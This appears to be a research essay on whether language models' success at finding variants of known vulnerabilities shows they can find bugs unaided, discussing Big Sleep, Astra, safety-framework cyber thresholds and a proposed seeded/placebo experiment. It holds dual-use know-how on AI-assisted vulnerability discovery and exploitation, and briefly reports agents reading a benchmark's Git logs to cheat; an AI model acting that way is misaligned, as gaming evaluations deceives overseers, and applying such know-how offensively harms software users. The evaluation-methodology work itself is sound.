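Finding variants is only weak evidence that a model can find bugs with no lead, because a model can be good at following a lead but bad at choosing where to look. Failing to find variants is stronger evidence that it can't, since a model that cannot follow a lead is unlikely to do better without one. This inference is no longer necessary for the strongest models, because in 2026 agents found thousands of bugs without being given a seed. It still matters for weaker models and for judging how much the 2024 SQLite discovery showed.

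### The case for counting it

Google Project Zero ended its account of the SQLite find with a broad conclusion: "When provided with the right tools, current LLMs can perform vulnerability research." Vulnerability research includes much more than looking for variants, and the team explained in the same post that variant analysis suited the models better than open-ended work. So the team was generalizing, at least loosely, from finding variants to vulnerability research as a whole.

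One reason to think that a model that finds variants can also find bugs with no lead is that the variants are new. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues argue that a model cannot have memorized a zero-day, and this holds for variants too. But much simpler tools also find new bugs. Grape found 24 by matching text patterns that a person had marked up, and nobody would expect it to find any without those patterns. A new bug shows that the whole search worked, including whatever the people and the seed contributed.

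A better argument is that most of the work is the same with or without a known vulnerability to start from. Once an agent has chosen a piece of code, it has to understand the code, think of a way it could go wrong, build an input and run the program. Naptime gave its models the same four tools for every task.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model finding new vulnerabilities during a test of how well it could exploit known ones. OpenAI first tested the model, Astra, on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but it might have been trained on some of those vulnerabilities, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8 that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra discovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them as part of an attack.

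OpenAI does not say whether the two new bugs resembled the ones it had supplied, so they may have been variants. Astra is also far stronger than any model from 2024. The case shows that one model had both abilities, but it does not settle whether a model could have the skills they share and still lack the others needed to find bugs with no lead.

In Heelan's experiment, o3 found the Kerberos bug much less often when he gave it nearly four times as much code. The size of the drop is uncertain because o3 found the bug so few times, but the result suggests that a model that can recognize a bug in a small piece of code may easily miss it in a larger one.

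Google Project Zero pointed out that human researchers also look for variants of known bugs. That makes Big Sleep's method respectable, but it doesn't show what the model could do without a known bug to start from. People who are good at finding variants are usually good at other kinds of bug hunting, because they learned both in the same years of practice. Models learn differently, and nobody has shown that the two abilities go together as closely in models as they do in people.

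The comparison with people does support the narrower claim that a model that is bad at variant analysis lacks one useful method for open-ended search. Experts rarely start from nothing, and neither did Anthropic's agent when it turned to Ghostscript's commit history. But the agent also had to think of looking for an old fix and then choose a good one, while in a variant test both steps are already done for the model.

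Finally, an agent can find a bug that is only loosely related to its seed. If the seed helped little, the agent must have done most of the finding itself, so such a bug should be better evidence of open-ended ability than a near copy. The SQLite bug's weak connection to its seed makes it a poor example of a variant but a more interesting discovery.

How much more interesting this is depends on the number of runs, which is unpublished. A handful would suggest that the agent was reliable and probably got some help from its seed. Hundreds would suggest that it hardly needed the seed but nearly always failed.

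### The case against

The main objection is that starting from a seed spares the agent the hardest part of the job. The Big Sleep team more or less conceded this when it wrote that a starting point removes "a lot of ambiguity". With a seed, the agent knows where to look and what kind of mistake to look for. There is also more likely to be a bug to find, which affects how far anyone can trust the agent's reports.

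For example, suppose a model flags 90% of faulty functions and 10% of sound ones. A good seed might lead it to 1,000 functions, of which 100 are faulty. It would then raise 90 correct flags and 90 false ones, and a person could reasonably check all 180. Without a seed, perhaps one function in 1,000 is faulty. The model would be just as accurate, but it would raise about 110 false flags for each correct one, and most maintainers would stop reading its reports.

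This is a realistic worry. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Lie, 2026) cites independent tests of models similar to Mythos Preview. In those tests, models that caught nearly every real bug also reported plausible vulnerabilities in correct, patched code.

There are two good replies. First, an automatic check, such as requiring the program to crash, removes most false reports before anyone sees them. Second, a developer with enough money can run an agent on every part of a large program, as Anthropic did with OpenBSD, so a model can find bugs there even if it does well only when it is looking at the right code.

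The first reply works for memory errors but not for logic bugs, which cause no crash. A seed also indicates what kind of mistake to look for, and searching every file doesn't replace that information.

Another objection, that people chose the seeds and the target, is probably weaker than it first appears, because the Big Sleep team did not know where the new bug was and removing trivial commits reveals very little. People also choose the target in open-ended experiments, as Anthropic did.

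Schneier and Lie complain that Anthropic showed the public "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" from Mythos Preview without its rate of false alarms. Their complaint applies more strongly to the SQLite experiment, where Google published one success without the total number of attempts. Even a very unreliable agent is likely to succeed at least once if it gets enough attempts. An agent with a 1% chance of success in each run has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 runs, and a 95% chance in 300.

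An unreliable agent can still be useful if each run costs little and a program checks the results. Only one of the thousand OpenBSD runs had to find the 27-year-old bug. The missing figures seriously weaken any claim about how good Big Sleep was in 2024, but they matter less to the claim that a model could do this at all, because one confirmed success establishes that.

### How far a pass should change our minds

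These arguments depend mostly on how often a model would pass a variant test without being able to find bugs with no lead. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real values.

Suppose that 20% of the models we might test are capable of open-ended discovery. A capable model passes the variant test 95% of the time, since one that can find bugs unaided should usually manage with help. A model that isn't capable still passes 60% of the time, because following a lead is easier. With 1,000 such models, the expected results are:

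| | Capable of open-ended discovery | Not capable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the variant test | 190 | 480 | 670 |
| Fail the variant test | 10 | 320 | 330 |
| All models | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 670 models that pass, 190 are capable, so a pass raises the probability that a model is capable from 20% to about 28%. Of the 330 that fail, 10 are capable, so a failure lowers the probability from 20% to about 3%.

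The likelihood ratio expresses the strength of each result in one number. It is the probability of the result if the model is capable, divided by its probability if the model is not. For a pass it is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.58. For a failure it is 0.05 / 0.40, or 0.125. Multiplying the odds we started with by this ratio gives the new odds. A 20% probability means odds of 0.25 (one to four), so:

- After a pass, the odds are 0.25 × 1.58 ≈ 0.396, and the probability is 0.396 / 1.396 ≈ 28%.
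- After a failure, the odds are 0.25 × 0.125 ≈ 0.031, and the probability is 0.031 / 1.031 ≈ 3%.

Under these assumptions, a pass multiplies the odds by about one and a half, while a failure divides them by eight. A failure is therefore more informative, but it is also less common, so the test would usually give the less informative result.

The conclusion depends on both pass rates. If the variants were so hard to find that incapable models passed only 10% of the time, a pass would raise the probability to 70%. A variant behind a long chain of calls is therefore a better test than a near copy of the seed.

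Failure is less informative if capable models often fail for reasons other than lack of ability. If capable models passed only 70% of the time, and incapable models still passed 60%, a failure would lower the probability that a model is capable only from 20% to about 16%. A capable model might fail because the test accepts only one particular variant, while an open-ended search can succeed with any bug. A tool may also be missing, as the tcl module was in Big Sleep's SQLite build, or the developer may have trained the model to refuse. OpenAI reported Astra's cyber results under Daybreak Blue, its access program for defensive work, instead of the more restrictive default settings.

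Running many tests doesn't fix the weakness of a single pass, because the tests aren't independent. A model that is good at following leads and bad at choosing them will keep passing. Ten passes in a row do show that the model is good at finding variants, but the tenth adds little to the first nine as evidence that it can choose leads. If the tests were independent and each pass multiplied the odds by 1.58, ten passes would raise the probability that it can from 20% to 96%, but this overstates the evidence because the same skill at following leads can explain every pass.

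Safety arguments already use failure in roughly this way. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. The developer lists the ways the model could cause harm, derives proxy tasks from them, and uses the model's results as evidence. A variant search would be a reasonable proxy for open-ended discovery because it should be easier. The argument works only if the developer has tried hard to get the model to succeed.

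### The debate after 2026

In 2024, the SQLite find was one of very few pieces of public evidence about what models could do in real software, so people had reason to argue about how far it generalized. Direct evidence has since replaced it, starting with the bugs Anthropic's agents found in early 2026.

OpenAI reported similar results in September. In tests led by human experts, Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened an HTML file. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to go from an ordinary user account to full control. Like Anthropic, OpenAI does not say how often the model used old fixes. Even so, variant tests are no longer needed to argue that a leading model can find bugs without being given a known one to start from.

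Judging by the dates, the variant results may have given early warning. Big Sleep found the SQLite bug in 2024, about 16 months before Anthropic reported its first few hundred bugs, and Heelan's test of o3 came between the two. Anyone who took the Big Sleep result seriously would have had more than a year to prepare.

They would have been right about the direction, but the warning was much less clear about speed, since the Big Sleep team itself thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably do as well. Its broad conclusion about vulnerability research also looks better now than the evidence justified in 2024.

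One sequence of events can't show that variant finding is a reliable warning sign. We would need to know how often models become good at finding variants but stay bad at open-ended discovery, and how often they become good at open-ended discovery first. In the sequence we have, nearly everything improved at once, including scores on coding tests and hacking exercises, which would have given much the same warning.

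Models may also have found variants first because researchers tried that first. Google's researchers started with variants because they expected the task to be easier for models than open-ended discovery. They published no comparable attempt at open-ended discovery with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model that found the SQLite bug, so nobody outside Google knows whether it would have failed. The later discoveries came from other companies' models, so they show what the industry achieved after 2024, but not that any particular model could find variants before it could find bugs with no lead.

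What the history does rule out is the pessimistic view that language models would get stuck at variants and never manage without a seed.

### What a variant score still adds

For the strongest models, a variant score adds almost no evidence about open-ended discovery. If we are already 95% sure that a model can find bugs with no lead, then with the pass rates in the example, a pass would raise our confidence to 97% and a failure would lower it to 70%. After a failure, it would be sensible to look for a fault in the test.

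The score can still be useful in itself. Maintainers want to know whether a model can check that their latest fix missed nothing, especially as models' own security patches often cover only part of a flaw. The score also gives some idea of how quickly an attacker could use a published fix to find a new vulnerability. But if the tests are too easy, they will stop distinguishing between strong models, as ExploitBench did once Astra scored 100%.

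Weaker models are more interesting because it is unclear what they can do. Schneier and Lie report that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published Mythos examples with smaller, cheaper, public models. Schneier and Lie take this as a reason to doubt how big an advance Mythos Preview was.

Whether Aisle's results show that a model can find bugs with no lead depends on what Aisle told the models, which Schneier and Lie do not describe. A model that spots a bug after someone has pointed it to the right function has shown much the same skill as one that finds a variant, but it hasn't shown that it would have looked there without help. The 2024 argument about Big Sleep therefore also applies to each cheaper model that reproduces a famous result.

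The stakes are higher for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's safety policy, describes cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes when the developer controls access, because the developer can withdraw a model after small-scale misuse comes to light. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded, so its developer has to judge the risk before release. This makes a cheap test that can rule out an ability more valuable.

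A model that fails a test at release may still succeed later, though, if users give it better tools, make more attempts or train it further. Naptime's tools greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows, so a developer that tested the model only with Meta's basic prompt would have underestimated what others could do with it.

### Harm without open-ended discovery

A model can be dangerous even if it needs a lead to find bugs. Attackers used variants long before language models could find them. A model that could only follow leads would still help attackers, since every published fix provides a new lead.

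Shephard (2026) raised this concern in *Public security analysis and LLM-assisted variant discovery*, posted in May 2026 to oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software. He wrote that he had been using language models to go through public bug records, code reviews, commit messages and advisories, and had found real vulnerabilities. He thought this material was becoming more useful for finding variants, regressions and related insecure patterns. A detailed explanation of how to exploit a bug, or of which nearby code is sensitive, can help an attacker even after the developers have fixed the bug.

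Shephard suggested that projects keep publishing advisories that tell the public what a flaw affects and how to fix it, but consider moving the deeper analysis to restricted channels. He acknowledged that this goes against some disclosure norms. The list's archive showed no replies by 4 June. His post gives no examples or count of the vulnerabilities he found, so it is better evidence that people are searching this way than of how well it works.

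Restricting the analysis might slow some attackers down, but the fix has to remain public in an open-source project, and a model can often work out the rest. In Wu and colleagues' tests of BugStone, replacing the patch with a written rule raised Llama 4's score by about 15 percentage points, but raised the stronger o4-mini's by only about five. If this pattern holds, withholding the human analysis will protect less as models improve.

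Restriction would also hurt defenders. Stone used public records to trace the Safari flaw to an earlier one, and the maintainers of related projects need to understand a mistake to check for it in their own code. Anthropic, explaining the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, cites the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more from vulnerability reports than attackers do. That view is about disclosing vulnerabilities, which Shephard also supports. It is less clear whether it holds for every detail of the analysis, and an argument based on how long people take to read bug records may not hold for models that read them all.

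People can supply leads that no public record contains. Schneier and Lie expect models to do worst on software unlike their training data, such as medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. But an attacker who knows one of these fields, and couldn't find a bug alone, could tell the model where to look. The model would then only need to follow the lead, so a test in which it searches alone would miss this danger.

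### How the safety frameworks treat the two abilities

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic publish frameworks that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. All three leave the distinction between variant analysis and open-ended discovery out of their main frameworks, though for different reasons.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one critical level for cyber risk. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The level does not depend on how the model found the vulnerabilities, so variants alone could meet it if they caused enough harm, and open-ended discovery would count only if it helped someone carry out an attack.

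The company does use weaker evidence in its "early warning evaluations", which it runs to judge how close a model is to a critical level. It sets alert thresholds that a model should reach before that level. A variant test could reasonably be one of these evaluations, since a pass would be a reason to look more closely and wouldn't have to prove anything by itself. The April 2026 version also added lower "tracked" levels for some risks, but not for cyber.

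OpenAI's thresholds depend more on what the model can find. A model reaches the "High" level if it can develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex intrusions. It reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a high-level goal.

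Both levels distinguish zero-days from known bugs, but a variant is also a zero-day. Someone could argue that choosing the seed is human intervention, so ordinary variant tests would not count towards the Critical level. An agent that finds its own seed in the commit history would not need that help, and its variants would count like any other bug. Of the three companies' criteria, the second route to Critical, which starts with only a goal, comes closest to requiring work without a lead.

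*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold in the 2025 version requires "automating" cyber work, even though models that can't work alone might still greatly increase what people can do. A person feeding seeds to such a model would be a good example. OpenAI's description of High does include meaningful help with intrusions, which partly answers the objection.

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows the order in which the two kinds of evidence can be useful. In early August 2026, the company said the model might reach the Critical level. After more tests, including the expert-led ones, it concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached it. OpenAI based the final decision on vulnerabilities that the model had found and exploited. By then the company was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026),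 so the thresholds may change.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but it has no cyber threshold. Anthropic covers cyber offense in a separate compliance framework, which it published to meet California's law on frontier AI. That framework sorts models' abilities into tiers.

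Anthropic aims to block requests to Claude Fable 5 for "high-uplift vulnerability finding", meaning finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find. It treats finding other vulnerabilities as lower-risk, though its filters still block many of those requests as a precaution. It also blocks automated exploit writing, partly because attackers can sometimes build exploits from public reports or patches.

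Under this rule, finding a variant close to its seed would often be permitted, because other models could find it too. Finding a subtle variant that only Fable 5 could find would be blocked, as would finding an equally difficult bug that had no seed. Anthropic also measures uplift against the tools available at the time. In one of its examples, tricking a model into finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a widely used logging library, would have helped attackers a great deal in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but would not help them today because every scanner can detect it.

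That makes sense for deciding what one company's model adds. It is less reassuring for whoever runs the affected software, because a variant that many public models can find is also easier for attackers to find. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, acknowledges that it is hard to set a threshold when what counts as an advanced capability keeps changing. Once most models can find a certain kind of variant, finding it will no longer distinguish a dangerous model, but maintainers will have less time to find the remaining copies after each fix.

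## How could a test measure what the known bug contributes?

The most direct test would ask one model to find the same hidden bugs with and without a known bug as a seed, and count how many more it finds with the seed. But this would overstate what the model learns from the seed, because a bug fix in the prompt can help even if it is unrelated to the hidden bug. A better experiment adds a run with an unrelated fix as a placebo. It also checks whether the model finds seeds on its own in the commit history.

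### Four conditions

The tester needs pairs of related bugs from real software. In each pair, developers fixed one bug, the seed, and later fixed a variant of it. The tester rolls the program back to just before the variant's fix and deletes all later commits, since they contain that fix. The same model then searches for the variant under four conditions, with the same tools and budget each time.

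| Condition | Fix in the prompt | Earlier commit history |
|---|---|---|
| No seed | None | Available |
| Placebo | An unrelated security fix from the same project | Available |
| True seed | The fix for the bug that the variant resembles | Available |
| No seed, no history | None | Removed |

Each comparison isolates one thing:

- True seed against placebo measures what the seed's content adds.
- Placebo against no seed measures the effect of having any fix to start from.
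- No seed with and without the history measures how much the model gains from past fixes that it looks up itself.

The placebo matters because a fix in the prompt describes a mistake but also suggests that the program has security bugs and gives the agent somewhere to begin. In Glazunov and Brand's tests, one sentence telling a small model to exploit a vulnerability greatly raised its score. All four prompts should therefore say that the program contains a vulnerability. The placebo should be about as long as the true seed and come with the same instructions, so that the agent cannot tell which one it has.

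For memory errors, the tester can score the results automatically. The agent succeeds if its input crashes the old version of the program but not the version with the variant's fix. An agent with no seed may well find a different real bug, so the tester should also count confirmed bugs of any kind.

### An illustrative result

Suppose a tester tries this on 40 hidden bugs, runs each condition five times, and counts a bug as found if at least three runs find it. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real model.

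| Condition | Bugs found, of 40 |
|---|---|
| No seed, no history | 9 |
| No seed | 12 |
| Placebo | 14 |
| True seed | 30 |

The model found 18 more bugs with the true seed than with no seed, but only 16 of those come from the seed's content, because an irrelevant fix also raised the count by two. Without a seed, the model found 12 bugs when it had the history but only nine when it didn't, which suggests that a quarter of the 12 depended on something it had looked up.

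A placebo can also distract the model. If the model had found only eight bugs with the placebo, it would have found 22 more with the true seed, a larger difference than between the true seed and no seed. The tester should report the true seed's results against both the placebo and no seed.

Some bugs are much easier to find than others, so the tester should compare the conditions bug by bug. Suppose the model finds 13 bugs with both the placebo and the true seed, 17 only with the true seed, one only with the placebo, and nine with neither. Only the 18 bugs with different outcomes help measure the effect of the seed's content. If the content made no difference, each of these bugs would be equally likely to be found only with the true seed or only with the placebo, and a split at least as uneven as 17 to 1 would occur about once in 7,000 experiments.

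The placebo's apparent effect is much less certain. Suppose the model finds four bugs only with the placebo and two only with no seed. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 69% of the time, so the true effect could easily be zero. The three bugs lost without the history are also weak evidence. Even if no other results changed, chance alone would make all three changes go in the same direction one time in four. Forty bugs are enough to detect a large effect of the seed, but detecting a small effect of the history would take many more.

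### The closest published comparisons

Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, ran part of this experiment on Chrome's V8 engine. Their system, AFuzz, gives an agent an old bug and has it work out the root cause, then look for the same problem elsewhere. They also ran AFuzz without old bugs, spending about $1,000 on each run.

| Model's reasoning effort | New bugs with seeds | New bugs without seeds |
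|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 4 | 0 |

The seeds seem to have helped, but the counts are tiny and each comes from a single run. In another experiment by Park and Yun, three ways of choosing 100 seeds led to two, three and six bugs, and they considered those differences inconclusive. Removing the seeds also removed the stage of the system that analyzes them, so the comparison changed two things at once.

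This test also had no placebo, such as runs seeded with unrelated fixes, and one could have mattered a lot here. With seeds, 92% to 99% of the agent's ideas were new, compared with 73% to 81% without them. The old bugs may have helped partly by sending the agent to different parts of V8, and unrelated fixes might have done that too.

Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) provide another partial comparison in *The History Is the Detector*. Their system, BugStone-E2E, a successor to BugStone, turns 2,710 past fixes from many projects into 1,033 rules. They tested it on an old version of the encryption library wolfSSL, using 64 vulnerabilities that wolfSSL's developers later fixed. BugStone-E2E found 33 of them, while three AI scanners without these rules found 22, 15 and 3.

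BugStone-E2E did this with a small, cheap model, whereas the other scanners used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so a stronger model does not explain its lead. But it also examined 6,099 places in small batches and reported 103 suspected bugs, about twice as many as any of the others, so some of its advantage may come from searching more thoroughly. Running the same system with rules from unrelated fixes would help to separate the effect of the known bugs from the effect of the search. The test would also have to leave out any rule that came from the fix for one of the hidden bugs.

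### Past fixes that the model finds or remembers

Even when a tester gives an agent no known bug, the agent can find one in the commit history and look for variants of it, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on Ghostscript. Unless one condition of the test removes the history, the tester could mistake skill at looking up old fixes for skill at finding bugs without them.

Agents read the commit history. Park and Yun noticed that their agents usually displayed only the newest commits, so they shuffled the list to make older ones appear too. They do not mention removing the history for the runs without seeds. Agents can also use the history to cheat. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes an audit in which agents could read a benchmark's Git logs to work out how it had been built.

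An agent can still learn about an earlier bug after the tester deletes the Git folder. Release notes, comments with bug numbers and the tests that developers add after a fix can all reveal it. So can the repaired code, since an agent may notice that one function has a check and a similar function lacks it. The tester can remove the notes and tests but has to leave the code, so even the strictest condition contains some evidence of the known bug.

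The model may also remember the seed, or the variant itself, from its training data. In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much recognizing the software helps a model. They disguised 20 vulnerable applications by changing product names, web addresses and other identifying details. Agents succeeded in 21.25% of attempts on the disguised versions and 40.83% with the names restored. For Copyparty, a file-sharing program, success rose from 2 of 12 attempts to all 12.

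Changing names would probably not disguise a program as famous as SQLite. The safest choice is a pair in which both fixes became public after the model's training data ends, but few pairs meet that condition. *PatchBench* (2026), which tests how well agents repair vulnerabilities, instead moves old vulnerabilities into the newest version of the same project and alters the code so that the original patch no longer works. If a search experiment used this method, the original fix would still be in the commit history, so the tester would have to remove it in all four conditions.

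### Why single runs mislead

In November 2026 the security company Echo announced that Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 had found almost entirely different problems in the same three widely used open-source projects (press release carried by IT Business Net, *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The models raised 446 possible issues. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo then removed duplicates, false positives, documented behavior and issues that an attacker could not reach. Of the 121 issues left, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two and one by all three.

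Echo concluded that different models find different bugs, and it sells a service that runs several of them. But *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) reports that each model searched each project only once, so the same pattern could have come from running one model three times. If each run had a one-in-six chance of finding any given issue, then of every 121 issues found, about 100 would turn up in only one run, 20 in two and one in all three.

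The three models may still differ, but Echo's data cannot separate differences between them from luck. In one case, only Mythos found a flaw that could crash a program as it added files to an archive. GLM-5.3 had never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol had read it while looking for a different kind of attack. On another run, each model might have looked somewhere else.

Repeated runs of one model vary, though often less than this. Wu and colleagues scanned an old version of Pillow, an image library for Python, ten times with identical settings. Each scan flagged between 125 and 147 places. Together the scans flagged 243 different places, of which only 56 appeared in all ten. The version contained five vulnerabilities that the model had a chance to judge and that developers later fixed. A typical scan caught one of the five, and the ten scans together caught four.

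How much a model's results vary between repeated scans depends on the bugs. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had several Claude models scan small JavaScript applications five times each. Of the 158 findings that the security company Snyk's analyzer also reported, 134 appeared in all five scans. Of the 161 other findings, 80 appeared only once. Some of those were false, but at least one type of extra finding was probably a real bug that Snyk's analyzer had missed.

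Even a true seed does not make a search reliable. Park and Yun took 21 bugs that AFuzz had already found and, for each bug, ran AFuzz five more times from the seed that had led to it. At its best setting, AFuzz found the bug again in 32 of 105 runs, or 30%.

A tester should therefore report the share of runs in which a model finds each bug, not just whether it ever does. Suppose a model finds a bug in 10% of runs without a seed and 50% with one. The chance of finding the bug at least once in five runs is 41% without the seed and 97% with it. In 50 runs, both figures are over 99%, which hides the fact that the seed reduces the average number of runs needed from ten to two. The number of attempts can also change how models compare. *CWE-bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can find and repair vulnerabilities without a diagnosis, found that agents with similar scores on one attempt gained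 very different amounts from retries.

Repeating each test is affordable. Testing 40 bugs five times under each of four conditions takes 800 runs. Park and Yun spent an average of $12 to $28 per seed at high reasoning effort, depending on how they organized the agents. At that rate, the whole experiment would cost roughly $10,000 to $23,000. Collecting 40 suitable pairs of bugs may be harder than paying for the runs.

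### Code with no variant left

A seed may also make a model report bugs that don't exist, because it hints that the program contains a similar mistake. To check this, the tester gives the model the same seed with a version of the program in which developers have also fixed the variant, so the correct answer is to report nothing.

Suppose a model points to the correct function in 30 of 40 vulnerable programs, but still points to it in 25 of the same 40 after the fix. It has mostly learned to find code that resembles the seed, and can't tell whether that code is safe. Repeating the check with the placebo and with no seed would show whether the true seed makes false reports more common.

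Nobody can prove that a large program has no variants left, so a person has to check anything the model reports in the fixed version. A confirmed report counts as a new bug. The check is most useful for logic bugs, where there is no crash to confirm a report.

### How far the variant is from the seed

The result of the experiment will depend heavily on how closely the variants resemble their seeds. A four-level scale would make this visible.

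| Distance | What the two bugs share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same function called | Both misuse the same function | Two Linux drivers use memory from devm_kzalloc without checking it |
| Same pattern | The same mistake in code that uses different functions | Two of V8's compilers store a count in too few bits |
| Same component | A part of the program, but not the mistake | The fix for a missing length check leads to a bad permission check in the same file server |
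| Loose link | Only that the seed led the searcher to the area | A change to SQLite's query planner leads to a bug in generate_series |

The V8 example shows how different two bugs with the same pattern can look. Big Sleep had found that Maglev, one of V8's compilers, stored the number of inputs to an operation in a 16-bit field, which a function with about 65,000 local variables could overflow. Starting from that bug, AFuzz found the same mistake in another compiler, Turboshaft. The two compilers store the number differently, and triggering the Maglev bug takes a JavaScript program, while triggering the Turboshaft bug takes a WebAssembly program with two jump tables of 33,000 entries each. A search for similar text would be very unlikely to connect the two bugs.

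If a bug fits more than one level, it should get the closest one. Two people should grade each pair independently before anyone runs the model. They need a definition of a component's boundaries beforehand, because without one, a grader who treats all of SQLite's virtual tables as one component could move Big Sleep's bug up a level.

A variant can be in a different project from the known bug. With 100 seeds from V8, AFuzz found 14 bugs in JavaScriptCore, the engine in Safari, and five in Firefox's engine, including one duplicate. One of the V8 bugs involved a cache that read a property from the wrong object, and JavaScriptCore had the same mistake in a different kind of cache.

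The tester could use ten pairs from each level and report the seed's effect for each level separately. If most of the 16 extra bugs in the illustrative example involved calls to the same function as their seeds, a text search might have found many of them without a model. Success on more distant variants would be better evidence of open-ended ability.

### What existing benchmarks give the agent

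No public benchmark seems to give the agent the fix for a related bug as a starting point. Three recent ones give it other kinds of help.

| Benchmark | Bugs | What the agent receives | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLoc Bench | 500 | The source code and the type of weakness | Naming the files that the fix changed | F1 score of 0.229 |
| HoF-Bench | 95 | The source code and the files to examine | Describing the same bug | 65 bugs in four passes |
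| AnonVul | 132 | A running application, with or without its source code | Breaking the intended security rule | 23.1% of attempts |

*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can find the right part of a program when it knows only what type of weakness to look for. The bugs come from 290 open-source projects. The model can use up to 15 commands to read the code but cannot run it. GPT-5.5 did best. In 38.4% of the tasks, no model named a single correct file.

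VLoc Bench also includes a version of the check on repaired code. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, correctly reported nothing in only 27.9% of the repaired projects. Antares-3B, a small model trained for this kind of search, was almost as good as GPT-5.5 at naming the right files but reported nothing in only 3.4% of the repaired projects. The benchmark counts any file named in a repaired project as an error, so some of these errors may have been reports of other real bugs of the same type.

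*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) does nearly the reverse. The scanner receives one to seven files that include the vulnerable code, but not the type of bug. Aisle, the company where the researchers work, had already found all 95 bugs with AI. The researchers tested ten small or inexpensive models, and the best, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the bugs over four passes. In 62% of the cases where a model found a bug, it did so in only some of the four passes. The median model found 81% of the bugs in JavaScript programs but only 31% of those in C.

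The bugs in HoF-Bench favor AI because an AI system had already found every one of them. The benchmark also gives no false-positive rate, since every task contains a bug and nobody checked the unmatched reports. But Simecek and colleagues do clarify that in Aisle's earlier reproduction of Anthropic's Mythos examples, too, someone had first isolated the relevant code for the models.

A true seed usually gives the agent some information about the type of mistake, as VLoc Bench does, and a hint about where to look, as HoF-Bench does. The much better results on HoF-Bench suggest that knowing where to look helps more. But this is only tentative evidence, because the benchmarks use different bugs, models and scoring, and HoF-Bench allows four passes. The four-condition experiment could test the idea by adding one prompt that names the component and another that names the type of mistake.

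AnonVul, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, comes closest to giving the agent no lead. It covers business-logic vulnerabilities, which let users break an application's own rules about who may do what. For example, a user with read-only access to Graylog, a program for managing system logs, could create a login token for an administrator. The agent knows it is looking for a logic flaw, but not which rule is at risk. A hidden monitor checks whether the agent has broken that rule.

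Claude Opus 4.8 did best, and the six systems in the main test together solved 63 of the 132 tasks. Access to the source code raised the average success rate from 11.1% to 18.1%. Agents failed most often because they never worked out which rule the application was supposed to enforce. Each system had only one attempt per task in each setting, with limits of 20 minutes and $5. The monitor counts only the intended bug, so GPT-5.4 failed on the code-hosting program Gitea despite reporting four other genuine defects.

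Priyanshu and colleagues list 20 other benchmarks and what information each one gives about the bug's location. Some supply a bug report, and one, AutoTrace, supplies the fixing commit. But that commit fixes the same bug the system has to locate, so AutoTrace measures how well a system can trace a known bug, not whether it can find a similar one.

### What a report of a variant should include

Most claims about variants will still come from searches of real software, without a control group. Readers can judge how much the seed and the model contributed if the report includes enough detail. Google Project Zero published the seed for Big Sleep's first SQLite bug, but not how many other seeds it had tried. Park and Yun gave more detail, listing the seed behind each of the 40 bugs that AFuzz found in V8 and stating that they had used about 750 seeds. Three of the 40 bugs were duplicates, so AFuzz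 found about one new bug for every 20 seeds.

A report of a variant should state:

- how many seeds the searchers tried, how they chose them, and how many led to nothing
- how many runs the model made from each seed, and the time or money allowed for each
- how many runs failed and why, with false reports, technical faults and refusals counted separately (safeguards blocked all 20 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts on AnonVul, which says nothing about its ability)
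- the total cost, including failed runs and the time people spent checking reports, and not just the cost of the run that succeeded
- what people decided, including the target, the prompt, the tools and any help they gave during the search
- how far the new bug is from its seed on a stated scale, and which past fixes the agent read before finding it
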